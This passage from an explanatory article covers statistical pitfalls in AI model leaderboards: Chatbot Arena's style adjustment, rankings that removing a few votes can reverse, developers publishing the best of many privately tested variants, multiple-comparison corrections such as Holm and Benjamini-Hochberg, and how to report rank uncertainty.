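The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis relies only on observed preferences and that length can go together with quality. If a worked explanation makes a reply both longer and better, the adjustment may take away credit the model deserved. Style also affects votes differently across uses, which is why Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

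### Rankings that two votes can reverse

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Because they refitted the ratings, every reversal they report is real, but the method may miss smaller sets.

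In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Surprising results like these affect ratings the most. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating nine times as strongly as a win raises it.

| Votes or games | Number removed to change the leader | Share |
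|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA games) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The method picks the most damaging votes to remove, a pattern that would not occur by accident. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, with a gap far smaller than its standard error. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

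The percentage of votes that must be removed to overturn a ranking can also mislead, because it can be tiny even when the evidence for the ranking is reasonable. In a contest of 10,000 votes between two models, a lead of 196 votes is just significant, and removing 2% of the votes, all of them for the leader, would reverse it. With a million votes, removing 0.2% would erase an equally significant lead.

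Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. In a study by Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million could change the top rankings. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also gain places without touching anyone's votes. Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested several unreleased variants on Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

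Suppose ten variants are equally good. For the highest of their scores to fall below some level, all ten have to fall below it, which is unlikely unless the level is well above the true one. On average, the best score is 1.54 standard errors too high, just like the best of ten equally good prompts. The table gives this excess in points, assuming equally strong opponents and no ties:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
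|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Going by the published intervals, a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

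Arena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher score gains even when the difference is due to chance.

Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

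Some of a real gain may also be deserved. If one variant really is better, its higher rating is correct, provided the developer releases the same version that people voted on. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say the testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few large companies. Arena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit variants if there is capacity.

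Private tests also give developers prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language-model judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

### What has changed on Arena

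Arena mainly addresses the selection effect by collecting new votes. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. If a score is 17 points too high after 1,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new ones, the combined score will be about 6 points too high. A score from the new votes alone would have no selection bias.

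Other changes deal with which models are compared. In July 2025, Arena began giving less weight to the most frequent match-ups so that heavily tested models don't dominate the fit, which made the intervals wider. In May 2026, it started counting votes from a new kind of comparison inside ordinary chats. Those votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias, similar to the style terms. Retired models now appear on a public list.

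Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap private tests, for example at three variants at a time. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several variants and privately shares the results and conversations from those tests with them. No fixed cap is stated. The selection bias in a published score should now fade, but outsiders still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

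### Comparing every pair

The same problem affects ordinary test scores. Twenty systems make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 are equally good, an average of 9.5 pairs (5%) will still look significantly different. The chance of at least one such false difference is about 92%.

*Holm's procedure* limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 190 pairs, the largest gap has to exceed about 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.

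The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead aims to keep the expected share of false claims among all the claims below 5%. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the k smallest. Four systems make six pairs, which might give these results:

| p-value | Holm's limit | Accepted by Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted by Benjamini-Hochberg |
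|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.018 | 0.0125 | No | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0167 | No | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0417 | No |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without any correction, five of the six differences would have counted as significant.

The choice of correction can change which gaps count as significant. Chandrahas found three MMLU gaps not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, only because Holm's method corrected for all 36 pairs of models. Each of the three is more than two standard errors wide, so it would have been significant if tested alone. With Benjamini-Hochberg, all 36 gaps would have been significant, because almost all the other p-values were tiny.

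Holm suits public claims that one system beats another, where a single mistake is serious, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits shortlists, where a few mistakes do little harm. But the original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent tests, and tests on pairs that share a system aren't independent.

Neither procedure lowers the winner's inflated score. Suppose the retailer tries ten prompts for one assistant, each on its own 500 questions, and their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring prompt will average 53.8%, but its true accuracy will average only 50.6%. Choosing it was still sensible, since it is probably a little better than the others. (If all ten prompts share the same questions, part of the noise is common to them and the exaggeration is smaller.)

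A fresh set of questions removes the bias, because the new questions played no part in the choice. If the retailer retests only the top two of its 20 assistants, it also has just one pair to compare instead of 190, so the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies. Each fresh set works only once. If the retailer changes the prompt after seeing the new result and tests again on the same questions, it is selecting on those questions too.

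### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Arena now publishes a *rank spread* next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above its lower end. For three models with intervals of 8 points either way:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
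|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,492 to 1,508 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,488 | 1,480 to 1,496 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,478 | 1,470 to 1,486 | 2 to 3 |

The spread shows uncertainty that a bare rank leaves out, but Arena's advice to treat models with overlapping spreads as tied is too cautious. A and C would count as tied because either could be second, even though A's whole interval lies above C's. A and B have overlapping intervals, but if their errors are independent, the 12-point gap between them is 2.1 standard errors, which would be significant in a single planned comparison.

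Those errors often aren't independent, and then no set of individual error bars can be right for every pair of systems. Suppose the retailer tests two versions each of assistants A and B on the same 500 questions. The two versions of A disagree on only ten questions, and the newer one wins nine of them, which gives it a statistically significant lead of 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The newer A also leads the newer B by 1.6 points, but these two disagree on 132 questions, so the standard error is 2.3 and the lead isn't significant.

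Error bars narrow enough to compare the two versions of A, and two equally similar versions of B, would make the comparison between A and B look far too certain, but widening them enough to compare A with B would hide the real improvement between versions. Wang makes the same objection to Arena's ratings, which combine the direct votes between two models with votes from their matchups against all the other models.

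Wang therefore recommends calculating the gap and its standard error separately for every pair of systems. For 20 systems, the table has 190 entries, too many for a leaderboard's front page but easy to publish alongside it. If the organisers also release the individual votes or item-level results, a buyer choosing between two systems can test that pair directly.
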